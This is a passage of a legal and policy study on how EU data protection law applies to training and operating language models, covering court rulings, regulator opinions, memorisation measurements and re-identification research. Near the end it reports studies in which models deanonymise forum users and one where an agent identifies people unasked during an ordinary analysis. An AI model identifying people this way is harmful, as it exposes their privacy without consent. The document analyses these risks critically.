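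The last step dealt with researchers who had made models reproduce their training data. Under the Court of Justice's case law, information counts as personal only if somebody could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. HmbBfDI thought extraction takes too much expertise and money to meet this test, and might be a crime under German law. In 2023, one research team put the cost of its queries at 200 dollars, but the authority objected that this figure left out the experts' time and the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text.

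The argument that a model holds only meaningless fragments would also apply to a paper file, whose letters mean nothing individually even though the file is about a person. The test should be whether the system as a whole produces "Mia Müller has lied" when someone asks. The argument that extracting personal data takes too much effort is stronger, but the effort required changes as methods improve. It also confuses proving that a model memorised a telephone number with using that number. A researcher needs the training text to prove memorisation, but a stranger can simply try ringing the number.

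Other regulators did not follow Hamburg. In October 2024 Baden-Württemberg's data protection authority wrote that a person may be identifiable from data coded as numbers, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. Providers therefore have to assess whether a model could output personal data to outsiders.

That December, the European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities work together, held in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. Models built to supply personal data from the training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never count as anonymous. For any other model, the developer has to show that the likelihood is insignificant both of someone extracting training data about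 a person directly from the model and of a user obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident.

The authorities must consider every means that the developer or anybody else is reasonably likely to use. They look at the training data, the cost and time involved, the available technology and who has access to the model. A model that only a company's employees can query may therefore pass with less testing than one that anyone can download. The developer bears the burden of proof. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it can find that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance.

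This comes close to the 1983 idea of effective anonymisation, which also depends on how much effort it would realistically take to identify someone and requires protection in advance. It lets developers reach the result that Hamburg would have granted them from the start.

Opinion remains divided, as the 2025 consultation shows. Of the 30 submissions that the federal commissioner's staff evaluated, a sixth held that language models are always anonymous, another sixth that they never are, and the rest wanted to weigh the risk in each case. Two public bodies took opposite sides. The digital rights association D64 (2025) argued that providers cannot verifiably show that people are unidentifiable, so the law has to treat their models as processing personal data. The risk of extraction was real or high according to 37 per cent of the answers and low according to 27 per cent. These are counts of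 opinions, and more than half of the submissions came from business, so they are poor evidence of the risk itself.

### How far the answer depends on who holds the model

The Court of Justice complicated the question on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. After a Spanish bank failed, the EU's Single Resolution Board collected comments from shareholders and creditors. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte, with names replaced by codes that only the Board could match to people. The judges held that a comment expressing an opinion relates to the person who wrote it. They also held that coded data is not always personal data for every recipient, because a recipient may have no realistic means of identifying the writers. The Board could identify them, so it had to tell them who would receive their comments.

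Applied to AI, the judgment suggests that the same parameters might be personal data for one holder and not for another. A developer that still has its training text can search it and recognise whose details the model has reproduced. A small firm that uses the model only to check spelling has no such text. In *Part 19* (2024), which predates the judgment, the Swiss law firm VISCHER argued along similar lines that whether the parameters are personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the output.

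The analogy is limited because Deloitte received codes that it could not link to people without a key, whereas a model that answers with a person's name and address has already identified them. *EDPS v SRB* therefore helps a firm whose use of the model is unlikely to reveal anything about an identifiable person. It does little for a company that offers a chatbot to the public, since any of millions of users might ask a question that elicits such information.

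### The Munich rulings on song lyrics

A German court has decided that a model can contain a text, though in a copyright dispute. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, reports that ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in reply to simple queries. On 11 November 2025 the court largely found for GEMA.

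The judges compared the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's answers and ruled out a chance match because the texts were too long and complex, according to PwC's *LG München*. They thought it irrelevant that the models held the lyrics only as probabilities. In the memorised passages, the probability of each correct token was often close to 100 per cent, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. The court concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models, in the words of Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, and forbade OpenAI to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany.

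EU copyright law lets people copy works for text and data mining, which is automated analysis that looks for patterns. OpenAI relied on this exception, but the judges held that memorisation is not analysis and leaves a copy of the work in the finished model. Similarly, a census office that reprinted some of its completed forms in a published report could not defend those pages as statistics.

The ruling is a limited precedent. The European Audiovisual Observatory stresses that it covers only the nine lyrics and is not final. *KI-Urteil* (2026), from the music site laut.de, reports that an appeal was still pending in July 2026. GEMA also brought a claim under the general right of personality, from which the right to informational self-determination derives, over altered lyrics that ChatGPT had attributed to the wrong authors. The court dismissed that claim, so the judgment does not settle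 any questions about personal data.

The same chamber ruled for GEMA again at the end of July 2026, this time against Suno, whose system generates music. The case concerned six songs, including *Daddy Cool* and *Forever Young*. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte* reports the presiding judge's reasoning that copyright cannot disappear in the middle if a song goes into training and comes out recognisably at the end. She had also presided over the OpenAI case, so the second ruling adds little independent confirmation. A British court reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, finding that an image generator had learned from the photo agency Getty's pictures without storing them.

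The Court of Justice may not settle the point soon. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian court hearing a publisher's claim asked whether the publisher's exclusive rights cover the use of press articles to train a language model. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice does not bind the judges, recommended that they decline to answer because the publisher had no evidence that Google had trained on its articles (CJEU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). In case the judges do answer, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) also analyses training and takes the view that it involves copying protected works.

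Even a clear answer in copyright law would carry over only partly to data protection. Copyright protects wording, so a model that paraphrases a newspaper report about somebody's bankruptcy may infringe no copyright and still disclose personal data. The Munich method of proof is also harder to use for people than for songs. A model is unlikely to produce a whole verse by chance, but it may give the right birth year for a woman called Mia Müller by guessing from when the name was common.

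### How much models memorise

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues showed that a language model can memorise personal data. They extracted 604 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and 32 of them included contact details. Developers have since trained much larger models on much more text, so these counts are a poor guide to current systems.

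The most detailed recent measurements concern books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), by Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, measures how likely a model is, given the first 50 tokens of a passage from a novel, to continue with exactly the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing so for 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book. That threshold is demanding, because getting 50 tokens right half the time requires a model to give each correct token a probability of almost 99 per cent on average.

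The result varied widely between books and between models. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the figure was 0.13 per cent. Meta's first Llama model of similar size reached only 4.4 per cent on Harry Potter. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor predictor of memorisation, and an average over the whole training text would hide the few works the model had retained almost entirely.

Those tests required access to the parameters. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested commercial systems that people can only query. They recovered about 77 per cent of the same Harry Potter book almost word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without getting round its safeguards, but only 4 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. This weakens Hamburg's assumption that extraction is exotic, at least for famous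 texts. It also shows that a provider's safeguards greatly affect how much text can be extracted.

None of this directly shows a risk to private individuals, because thousands of web pages quote Harry Potter, while somebody's address may appear on only one. Bortnikov and Gosten note that many studies measure memorisation in general rather than memorisation of personal data, which is partly why the commissioner asked for practical evidence. Some respondents claimed that models output only data about public figures. The pattern in the book tests makes that plausible as a tendency, but it does not protect a private person whose details many websites have copied, for example after a data leak or a scandal.

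### A worked example: 5,000 people out of 50 million

Suppose that a collection of training text names 50 million people, and that somebody could extract personal data about 5,000 of them, or 0.01 per cent, from the finished model. The European Data Protection Board requires the likelihood of extraction to be insignificant for *any* person whose data the developer used. The average risk is one in 10,000, but for these 5,000 people it is high. A statistical office that accidentally published 5,000 census forms could not defend itself by pointing to the millions it had kept secret.

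The developer can reduce the number at several stages. The effects in this table are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic:

| Measure, added to those above it | People named in the text | Share exposed | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 million | 0.01% | 5,000 |
| Filter out text that names four-fifths of the people | 10 million | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| Remove duplicate passages, halving the share | 10 million | 0.005% | 500 |
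| Block nine in ten disclosures in the chatbot's answers | 10 million | 0.0005% | 50 |

The last row applies only to people who use the chatbot. Anyone with a copy of the parameters can run the model without the filter, so for them the number stays at 500. The Board therefore wants authorities to consider direct access to the model as well as queries.

A stronger measure is differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much any one piece of text can change the parameters. Google used it to train VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, and detected no memorisation in its tests. But the model performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The guarantee applies to each 1,024-token passage rather than to each person, so people mentioned in many documents get weaker protection.

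Removing somebody after they complain is harder. Respondents to the German consultation said that a developer can reliably remove a person's data only by deleting it from the training text and retraining the model, which others considered too expensive. About 76 per cent of the answers favoured filtering the system's inputs and outputs, although the commissioner's staff recorded the objection that filters do not fix the underlying problem.

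An auditor checking the developer's figure would need access to the training text, since otherwise a correct answer might be a lucky guess. As a control, the auditor could ask the same questions about people who do not appear in the text. If the model gives the right home town for 2 per cent of them, a similar rate among people who do appear is no evidence of memorisation.

The auditor also has to test a large number of people. If a random sample of *n* people yields no disclosure, the true share of people affected could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. After a clean test of 1,000 people, the share could still be 0.3 per cent, or 150,000 people out of 50 million. Even 30,000 clean results would not rule out disclosure for 5,000 people. The auditor would do better to concentrate on people whose details recur in the text, where memorisation is most likely,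 and to report their results separately.

The number of attempts also matters. If the model outputs a telephone number in one answer out of 100, a single question will probably miss it, but 100 questions have a 63 per cent chance of revealing it at least once. A report that somebody "could not extract" any data is of little use unless it includes the number of attempts.

The Board lists the documents that an authority should ideally find: the sources of the training text, the measures taken for each, and reports on who tested the model, when, how and with what result. It adds that passing a test against known attacks proves resistance only to those attacks. A developer that relied on a model's anonymity in 2024 may therefore have to show it again once researchers find a better attack.

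## Finding a lawful ground for training on personal data

A developer that trains a model on text about people processes personal data, even if it can later show that the finished model contains none. The GDPR therefore requires a lawful ground before the work begins. The developer can ask people for consent, rely on its legitimate interest and let them object, wait for a statute written for the purpose, or try to keep personal data out of the text. Developers often choose legitimate interest, and the best-known German ruling on it concerns Meta's use of public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

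### What changes when nobody has to answer

In 1983 the state compelled adults to answer a fixed list of questions under a published law. An AI developer copies text that people have already put online, which requires no statute or questionnaire. This looks like a milder intrusion because nobody risks a fine, but several protections of 1983 depended on the compulsion and the legal form it took.

The complainants could read § 9 of the Census Act months before census day, object to it and obtain an order that stopped the count. Developers that collect web pages usually publish nothing comparable, so most people cannot challenge the collection before it happens. People who received a census form could also leave out the voluntary telephone number, ask the census office questions, or refuse and risk a fine. A woman whose name is collected from a sports club's old results page has no such opportunity.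 The GDPR does require developers to inform people whose data they collect indirectly, unless this would take disproportionate effort. In its December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) insisted on a strict reading of that exception.

Statistical confidentiality offers little protection here, because anyone can already read the text. A statistical office also needs people's trust to get truthful answers, but a developer can collect posts written years ago for other readers without that trust.

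The GDPR gives people one right the census law did not, which is to object when a developer relies on legitimate interest to use their data. Personal data also remains covered by data protection law after it is put online. The reasoning of the 1983 census judgment supports this, since the significance of a fact depends on its use, and a post written for neighbours is used differently in a training set.

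### Consent

The checks in the 1983 census ruling apply to laws that restrict the right to informational self-determination. Someone who freely agrees to a use of their data is exercising that right, so consent would avoid most of the checks if refusing were a realistic choice.

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and people can withdraw it at any time. It suits a project with a known group of participants, such as actors who record their voices for a speech model. It does not suit text from the web, because the developer would have to find and ask everyone the text mentions, and the author of a post cannot consent on behalf of the neighbour she complains about. The law firm Noerr calls reliance on consent for AI training barely workable in practice. If someone withdraws consent, the earlier training does not become unlawful, but the model may have memorised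 their data.

### A specific statute

A statute would come closest to what the Federal Constitutional Court demanded in 1983. Parliament could, for instance, let developers train on certain kinds of published text for listed purposes, require them to remove the names of private people, and give a supervisory authority access to the text. People could then read the rules and challenge them in court.

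No law gives companies a specific ground for training AI on personal data. The Cologne judges who decided the Meta case looked for one in the EU's AI Act and found none. Germany could hardly pass such a law itself, since the GDPR's grounds apply uniformly across the EU, so the legislation would have to come from Brussels.

The copyright exception for text and data mining is a rule of this type, and rightholders can opt out of it. In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed an appeal by the photographer Robert Kneschke, who had sued the non-profit association LAION for using one of his pictures for AI training (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). But the copyright opt-out belongs to the photographer and gives the person in the photograph no say. A statute on personal data would have to let that person object as well.

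### Leaving personal data out

Training on anonymised text would be the least intrusive option. The 1983 judgment supports it, since the court required parliament to consider whether an anonymous survey would work as well. Text without personal data also falls outside the GDPR.

Filters miss some personal data, and filtering is itself processing. A developer that downloads a forum and then deletes the names has already collected them, so it still needs a lawful ground for the collection. The EDPB recommends replacing names and email addresses with invented ones where the real ones do not matter, and suggests that they may often not matter for language models. A developer that takes such measures still needs a lawful ground, but the measures help determine whether it can rely on legitimate interest. If a model trained without personal data would do the job, training on personal data is unnecessary.

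### The three steps of the legitimate-interest test

An authority that relied on legitimate interest would fail the 1983 test immediately, because it would have no statute. (The GDPR also bars authorities from using this ground for their public tasks.) A company may use it if it passes three steps, and the EDPB's opinion explains how regulators should apply them to AI models:

1. The company must pursue a legitimate interest. The interest has to be lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
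2. The processing must be necessary. The training has to serve the interest, and no less intrusive method may be reasonably available that would serve it as well. The amount of personal data matters here.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

The second and third steps resemble the proportionality test in German constitutional law, except that the company does the weighing itself and has to document it. The first step allows a less precise purpose than the Court required for files on individuals. Even so, a developer cannot give only "AI" as its purpose. The EDPB expects it to describe the type of model, its likely functions and whether it will sell the model to others, as far as it knows at the time.

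In the third step, the EDPB takes into account people's interest in "self-determination" and in keeping control of their data. It adds that indiscriminate collection may make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves. The judges made the same argument in 1983. Like them, the EDPB cites no study at that point.

The weighing also depends on what people could reasonably expect. Regulators should consider whether people made the data public themselves, whether they have any relationship with the company, and whether they know that the data is online. Mentioning AI training in a privacy policy does not by itself show that people could expect it.

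If the balancing test goes against the developer, it can add safeguards that the law does not already require. It might wait between collecting the text and using it, to give people time to respond, or skip websites whose operators refuse scraping. It can also offer an unconditional opt-out. The ordinary right to object is weaker, because people must give reasons based on their particular situation, and the developer may continue if it shows compelling grounds that override theirs.

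### What Meta announced

In March 2024, Meta told the Irish data protection authority, its lead regulator in the EU, that it wanted to train its language model on European users' data. It informed users on 10 June and planned to start on 26 June. The Irish authority, German consumer advocates and others objected, and Meta postponed the plan. The Irish authority then asked the EDPB for the opinion described above.

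On 14 April 2025 Meta announced a new start date, 27 May. It would train on everything adult users had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram, including photos, comments, reviews and metadata, as well as people's conversations with its AI. On the Irish regulator's recommendation, it had added a way to object and measures to remove identifying details from the text. The regulator did not prohibit the training, but told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the measures worked.

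Users could keep their posts out of the training set by making them private, or by leaving them public and objecting through an online form. Facebook had a single setting to make all posts private, while Instagram users had to make their whole account private. Meta told users about these options in the apps and by email, and they had about six weeks to act. According to an official Icelandic notice on Ísland.is, without an objection by the end of May, content might enter training data from which nobody could remove it. In *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*, Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, doubted that training was compatible with the social purpose for which people had posted, and questioned whether Meta needed all public content regardless of relevance or sensitivity.

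On 12 May, the consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training on posts, but did not challenge the use of conversations with the AI. Two days later, the Austrian privacy group noyb announced that it was sending Meta a cease-and-desist letter, according to a timeline by CR-online (2025).

### Why the Cologne court let the training go ahead

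The court rejected the application on 23 May, four days before the training was due to start. The consumer centre, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, has published the judgment.

On the first step, the judges accepted Meta's interest in a chat assistant adapted to regional habits. On the second, the consumer centre argued that Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or only people's conversations with the AI, and that it had to show that it needed every item of data. The judges saw no sufficiently reliable alternative. They reasoned that if legitimate interest can in principle justify AI training, as the EDPB accepts, courts must not set conditions that nobody could meet. But accepting a ground in principle does not guarantee that a particular project can satisfy it, which weakens the judges' argument.

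The third step took up most of the reasoning. The posts were already public and search engines could find them, so the judges thought new harm, for example at work, was unlikely. They still regarded the training as an intrusion on people's right to decide about their data. They also acknowledged that the model could memorise personal data, that nobody can fully explain how it works, and that it would be open to an unforeseeable number of users. In favour of the training, they also counted the removal of identifying details and the chance to object. They thought the objection form was easy to use and the average user could understand the email.

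The judges wrote that other companies' habit of taking data from the web was irrelevant to what people should expect, because the habit might itself be abusive. People could expect Meta to train on posts made from 26 June 2024, the start date it had first announced. The judges found no such expectation for older posts, which on Facebook may go back many years. They still rejected the whole application, so the lack of expectation for older posts was not decisive. According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, the court saw potentially significant harm to people's rights but did not think it outweighed Meta's interest.

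The consumer centre also relied on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that forbids the largest platforms to combine people's data from different services without consent. The judges decided that "combining" meant deliberately linking data about the same person, and that putting broken-up, partly de-identified posts from Facebook and Instagram into one unstructured collection did not count. They noted that some German scholars disagree. The judges' distinction resembles the one the Constitutional Court drew in 1983 between separate census answers and linked personality profiles. It fits the training set better than the finished chatbot, because someone may ask the chatbot about a particular person.

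The ruling came from urgent proceedings, so Meta only had to show that its account was more likely than not to be true, and the judges could not put questions to the Court of Justice. The judgment is final for the urgent application, but the parties can still bring a full action, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*.

At the hearing, Thomas Fuchs, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, told the judges that training could be lawful for posts published after mid-2024, but had doubts about details such as number plates and credit card numbers. He had started urgent proceedings against Meta that month, as the law firm Taylor Wessing reported, and did not pursue them after the Cologne ruling.

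### What an objection cannot reach

The judges acknowledged that the right to object had limits. An objection covered only the user's own account. If a user posted about a colleague, the colleague could not keep the post out of the training data, even with an account of their own, because only the person who posted it could make it private or object. Schools, nurseries, companies and fan pages could not object at all. Meta excluded the accounts of minors, but the judges recognised that adults and institutions also post photographs of children.

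| Personal data | Who could keep it out of the training set |
|---|---|
| A user's own public post | The user, by objecting or making it private |
| A user's public post about someone else | The user who posted it |
| A child's photo on a nursery's public page | The nursery, by not making it public |
| A post already used in training | Nobody, completely |

The court's view of sensitive data, such as information on health or religion, widens this gap. The GDPR generally prohibits processing such data, with an exception for data that people have manifestly made public. The judges applied the exception to users who write about themselves in public posts, as heise online's *Cologne ruling* explains. When the post concerns someone else, they assumed that the prohibition takes effect only once that person asks for the data to be removed from the post or the training set. The judges were not entirely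 sure of this, and with good reason. If someone wrote publicly about a cousin's depression, the cousin would have to find the post and ask for removal before the prohibition protected him, although it exists so that people do not have to ask.

Adults answered the census for the children in their household, but the duty of confidentiality covered everyone on the form. When a public post contains other people's data, their protection depends on the account holder, who may have no reason to object to its use in training.

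Objecting late is also of limited use. The Cologne judges noted that Meta could delete data from a trained model only to a limited extent, and that it had achieved its aim once the model was trained. A person who objects after training can keep their data out of the next training run but cannot undo the last one. A similar risk of irreversible harm weighed heavily in the Constitutional Court's decision to stop the census in April 1983. The Cologne judges treated it as one factor among several, partly because they provisionally assessed whether the training was lawful, which the Constitutional Court had declined to do for the census at that stage.

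If a developer has trained a model on personal data unlawfully, the EDPB says that a regulator may impose a fine or order the deletion of part of the dataset or, if that is not possible, of the whole dataset or even the model. The measure must be proportionate, and the regulator can consider whether retraining would be enough. A company that buys the model should check where the training data came from, and it cannot ignore a finding by a court or regulator that the training was unlawful. But if the developer can prove that the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, and the unlawful training should not affect its later use. A developer that trained a model unlawfully could therefore keep the benefit, unless a regulator acts against the training itself.

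### The proposal to write AI training into the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to several digital laws. One part amended the AI Act, mainly by postponing deadlines, and has been in force since July 2026. The part that would change the GDPR, a separate proposal, is not yet law.

The Commission proposed a new Article 88c that would let companies rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI systems, subject to conditions. It also proposed changing the definition of personal data. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, would not count as personal data for a body that has no means of identifying the people.

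The governments of the member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, rejected the new definition of personal data early on. The EU's data protection authorities had objected that a definition should say what personal data is instead of what it is not, as reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The governments changed their minds on AI. In April 2026 they opposed Article 88c, according to Agence Europe (2026), although the data protection authorities had accepted it in principle if it came with safeguards. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reports that the provision returned in September. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, and the two will then negotiate the final text with the Commission.

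*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the Council's version, now called Article 88 *bis*. Companies could base the development and operation of AI on legitimate interest, but would still have to weigh it against people's interests. People would have the right to object to any use of their personal data for AI, whatever its legal ground. Training text could contain sensitive data only incidentally. A company that found some would have to delete it or, if this were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The definition of personal data stays the same, but a new Article 25a adopts part of the Commission's idea. Pseudonymised data would not be personal for a recipient that cannot identify anyone, but would become personal again if the recipient passed it to somebody who can.

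The new article would not have saved § 9 of the 1983 Census Act, because the ministries' records included addresses.

Supporters mainly argue that the change would bring legal certainty. Noerr welcomed Article 88c for this reason and thought moving its content into a recital, as governments had planned in the spring, would send the wrong signal. Aura Salla, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, says Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows the use of data. The other, Marina Kaljurand, cannot imagine Europe becoming more competitive by eroding fundamental rights (Ströbele Romero 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). The two have more than 1,500 amendments from other members to work through.

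Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR does not single out technologies and should not start doing so with AI. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. But the German government objected mainly to weak protection of trade secrets, so its vote is poor evidence that it opposed AI training.

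The sharpest criticism comes from noyb's *AI* (2026), which calls the text a "digital expropriation" and says the law would automatically assume that AI companies' interests prevail, even over those of people who have never been their customers and whose data is decades old. That claim goes further than the text Cornelißen describes, which keeps the weighing of interests. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, argues more carefully that a special rule for AI risks creating a presumption in favour of reusing data on a large scale. Noyb is more convincing when it says that the Council's safeguards add little, because the right to object already applies to legitimate interest.

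Both sides probably overstate how much the clause would change. The EDPB and the Cologne court already accept legitimate interest as a possible ground, and ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* concludes that Article 88c would clarify the law without transforming it. The clause would matter mostly in close cases, where a company could cite a provision written for AI to a regulator that doubted its project.

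Even if a legislature passed it, the clause would not be the kind of statute the Federal Constitutional Court had in mind in 1983. It names a technology but lets each company decide the purposes, the kinds of data and the recipients. If a German law had let ministries use census records "for the development and operation of AI", the judges would have objected, as they did to the "lawful tasks" in § 9.

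## Judging what an AI system infers about a person

A developer may follow every rule on collecting training text and still release a model that can infer things people never disclosed, such as their town, income or health, from a few forum posts. The 1983 census judgment remains a useful guide to such inferences. The Federal Constitutional Court held that with automatic processing, no data is insignificant any longer. The judges offered no evidence for this, but simple arithmetic and recent experiments now support it.

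### How few details single out a person

The 1983 judges let researchers have records without names or addresses, but these could still contain a person's sex and date of birth. Suppose they also showed the town.

Eighty birth years, 365 birthdays and two sexes give 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations. In a town of 20,000 whose residents are spread evenly over them, the chance that no one else shares a given resident's combination is (1 − 1/58,400)^19,999, or about 71 per cent. About 14,200 people would be the only ones in town with their date of birth and sex.

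Real residents cluster in certain birth years, which lowers the share who are unique. If half the town were students born within the same ten years, only 25 per cent of the students would be unique, compared with 82 per cent of everyone else, and the share for the whole town would fall to 54 per cent. The calculation also leaves out people over 80, who are the most exposed. In a town with 20 residents aged 90, each has a 97 per cent chance of being unique.

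A statistical office can reduce the risk by making details less exact. The next table assumes the same even spread, and 50 equally common occupations that are unrelated to age or sex.

| Details in the record | Combinations | Residents who are unique |
|---|---|---|
| Month and year of birth, sex | 1,920 | Almost none |
| Date of birth, sex | 58,400 | 71% |
| Month and year of birth, sex, occupation | 96,000 | 81% |
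| Date of birth, sex, occupation | 2,920,000 | 99% |

Leaving out the day of birth protects nearly everyone from being identified, but only until the office adds one more answer. An official who reviews a questionnaire one question at a time will therefore miss the dangerous question.

To put a name to a unique record, someone needs a second list, such as the civil register. The match is most reliable in a full census, because in a sample survey the matching record might belong to another resident with the same birthday. Latanya Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) estimated that date of birth, sex and postal ZIP code single out about 87 per cent of Americans.

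### Why re-identification did not worry the judges in 1987

Opponents of the second census argued that the new law was unconstitutional because officials could still identify the people in the records. A three-judge chamber of the Constitutional Court rejected this argument, writing that the critics had ignored the real conditions for re-identification, especially data security and the need for "additional knowledge". The federal government quoted this passage in its report to parliament.

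An order of 18 December 1987 went further. Some people gave such unusual answers that statistical office staff could easily recognise them even without a name or address. The chamber held that the law still satisfied the duty to anonymise early, and that parliament did not have to excuse these people from answering. Their protection depended entirely on the staff's duty of confidentiality.

The chamber's point about security holds for any technology, because nobody can match a record they cannot access. But records have to be secure in practice. Berlin's data protection commissioner found in his *Bericht des Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragten zum 31. Dezember 1987* (1987) that the census law met the Court's requirements. He also reported that outsiders could have reached Berlin hospital data through an international research network.

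The point about additional knowledge has held up less well. In 1983 the Court saw no harm in passing on finished statistics, but in the United States even published tables have turned out to reveal information about individuals. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) showed that someone could accurately reconstruct the individual records behind that census's tables. The attack then used age and sex to link the records to a commercial database, which supplied names and addresses. According to *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022), the Census Bureau's chief scientist had declared that as many as 179 million people could be re-identified this way.

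The Bureau confirmed the matches by comparing them with its confidential file, which an outsider would not have had. The commercial data also agreed rather poorly with the census records, so an outsider would have had many wrong names and no certain way to tell which they were. The German judges' objection about additional knowledge still applied, though to a smaller part of the problem than they had assumed.

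### What language models can work out

With a language model, much of the additional knowledge comes from the model itself or from the web. Staab, Vero and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) by asking nine models to infer eight traits, including age, income, place of residence and relationship status, from 520 Reddit profiles. The models' first guess was right up to 85 per cent of the time, and they cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and took a 240th of the time. GPT-4 concluded that one commuter came from Melbourne because the commuter had complained about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use there. Models still inferred many traits after software had removed the obvious personal details, because slang and context remained.

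The researchers had no record of the users' true traits. They labelled the profiles themselves, so the 85 per cent measures how often a model agreed with careful human readers.

Later studies went from guessing traits to naming people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn, where people use their real names. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user to a language model that could search the web by itself. The model identified 226 of the 338 users (67 per cent), and nine in ten of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

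In another test, the team's software searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for those of 987 LinkedIn users. It found 45 per cent of them, and one in a hundred of its matches was wrong. An older method, adapted from research on film ratings, found 0.1 per cent.

Comments about films are the clearest example of how trivial facts can together identify a person. Lermen and colleagues compared people's posts in a general film forum with their posts in more specialised ones, using only their opinions of films. When the two sets of posts shared one film, the software matched about 3 per cent of users; when they shared ten or more, it matched 48 per cent. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave models two film ratings per person, with slightly wrong dates and scores, and a pool of 1,000 anonymous viewers. Results depended heavily on the model, with GPT-5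 picking the right viewer 79 per cent of the time and Claude 4.5 doing so 53 per cent of the time.

Ko and colleagues also found that an agent may identify someone without being asked. In a benchmark of documents with hidden connections, they requested only an ordinary analysis, and Claude 4.5 linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. A rule that forbids people to *seek* someone's identity would not cover this.

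These success rates do not apply to the average person. As Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, people who link their accounts are probably easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, provide a useful comparison. They generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best set-ups named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of cases, taking between 41 and 258 seconds on average. Among 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without identifying details, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. (The true share may be higher, since nobody outside Anthropic knows who the other people are.)

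*AgentDoxx* is also a modern test of leaving out names, the safeguard in § 9 of the Census Act. Wen and Li masked names and similar terms in 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had already identified. At least one model still identified the subject in 85 per cent of them. Three models that anyone can download identified the subjects of 15 to 28 per cent of all the interviews from what they had memorised, without searching the web. Blocking web searches or adding safeguards to a commercial chatbot therefore offers only partial protection.

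Models can also attribute a text to the wrong person. When an agent had found the right name in its search results but gave a different answer, 82 per cent of those answers named someone else. A person can therefore be harmed by an inference drawn from a text they did not write.

### How much of the 1987 reasoning survives

The closest recent parallel to passing on census records is the sharing of search data. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share search data with competitors, and in July 2026 the European Commission specified how Google must anonymise it first. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tried to find 98,501 named people, such as conference speakers and participants in sports events, in a sample of the data. They built a profile of each person from public sources and looked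 for matching searches. Google supplied the data and checked the matches.

They succeeded for 0.094 per cent, or about 93 people. A confirmed match took three hours and cost about 105 euros, which they thought was too little to deter anyone. They still judged the risk insignificant because it was below their limit of 0.47 per cent. However, the result for one region was above that limit, which they set on the assumption that the companies receiving the data keep it secure and control who uses it.

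*Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) tried to identify people more directly, by looking for those who had typed their own names into a search. Several people in Spain had asked what numerology revealed about their full names. Some names were so rare that public sources listed only one matching person, in the province where the search was made.

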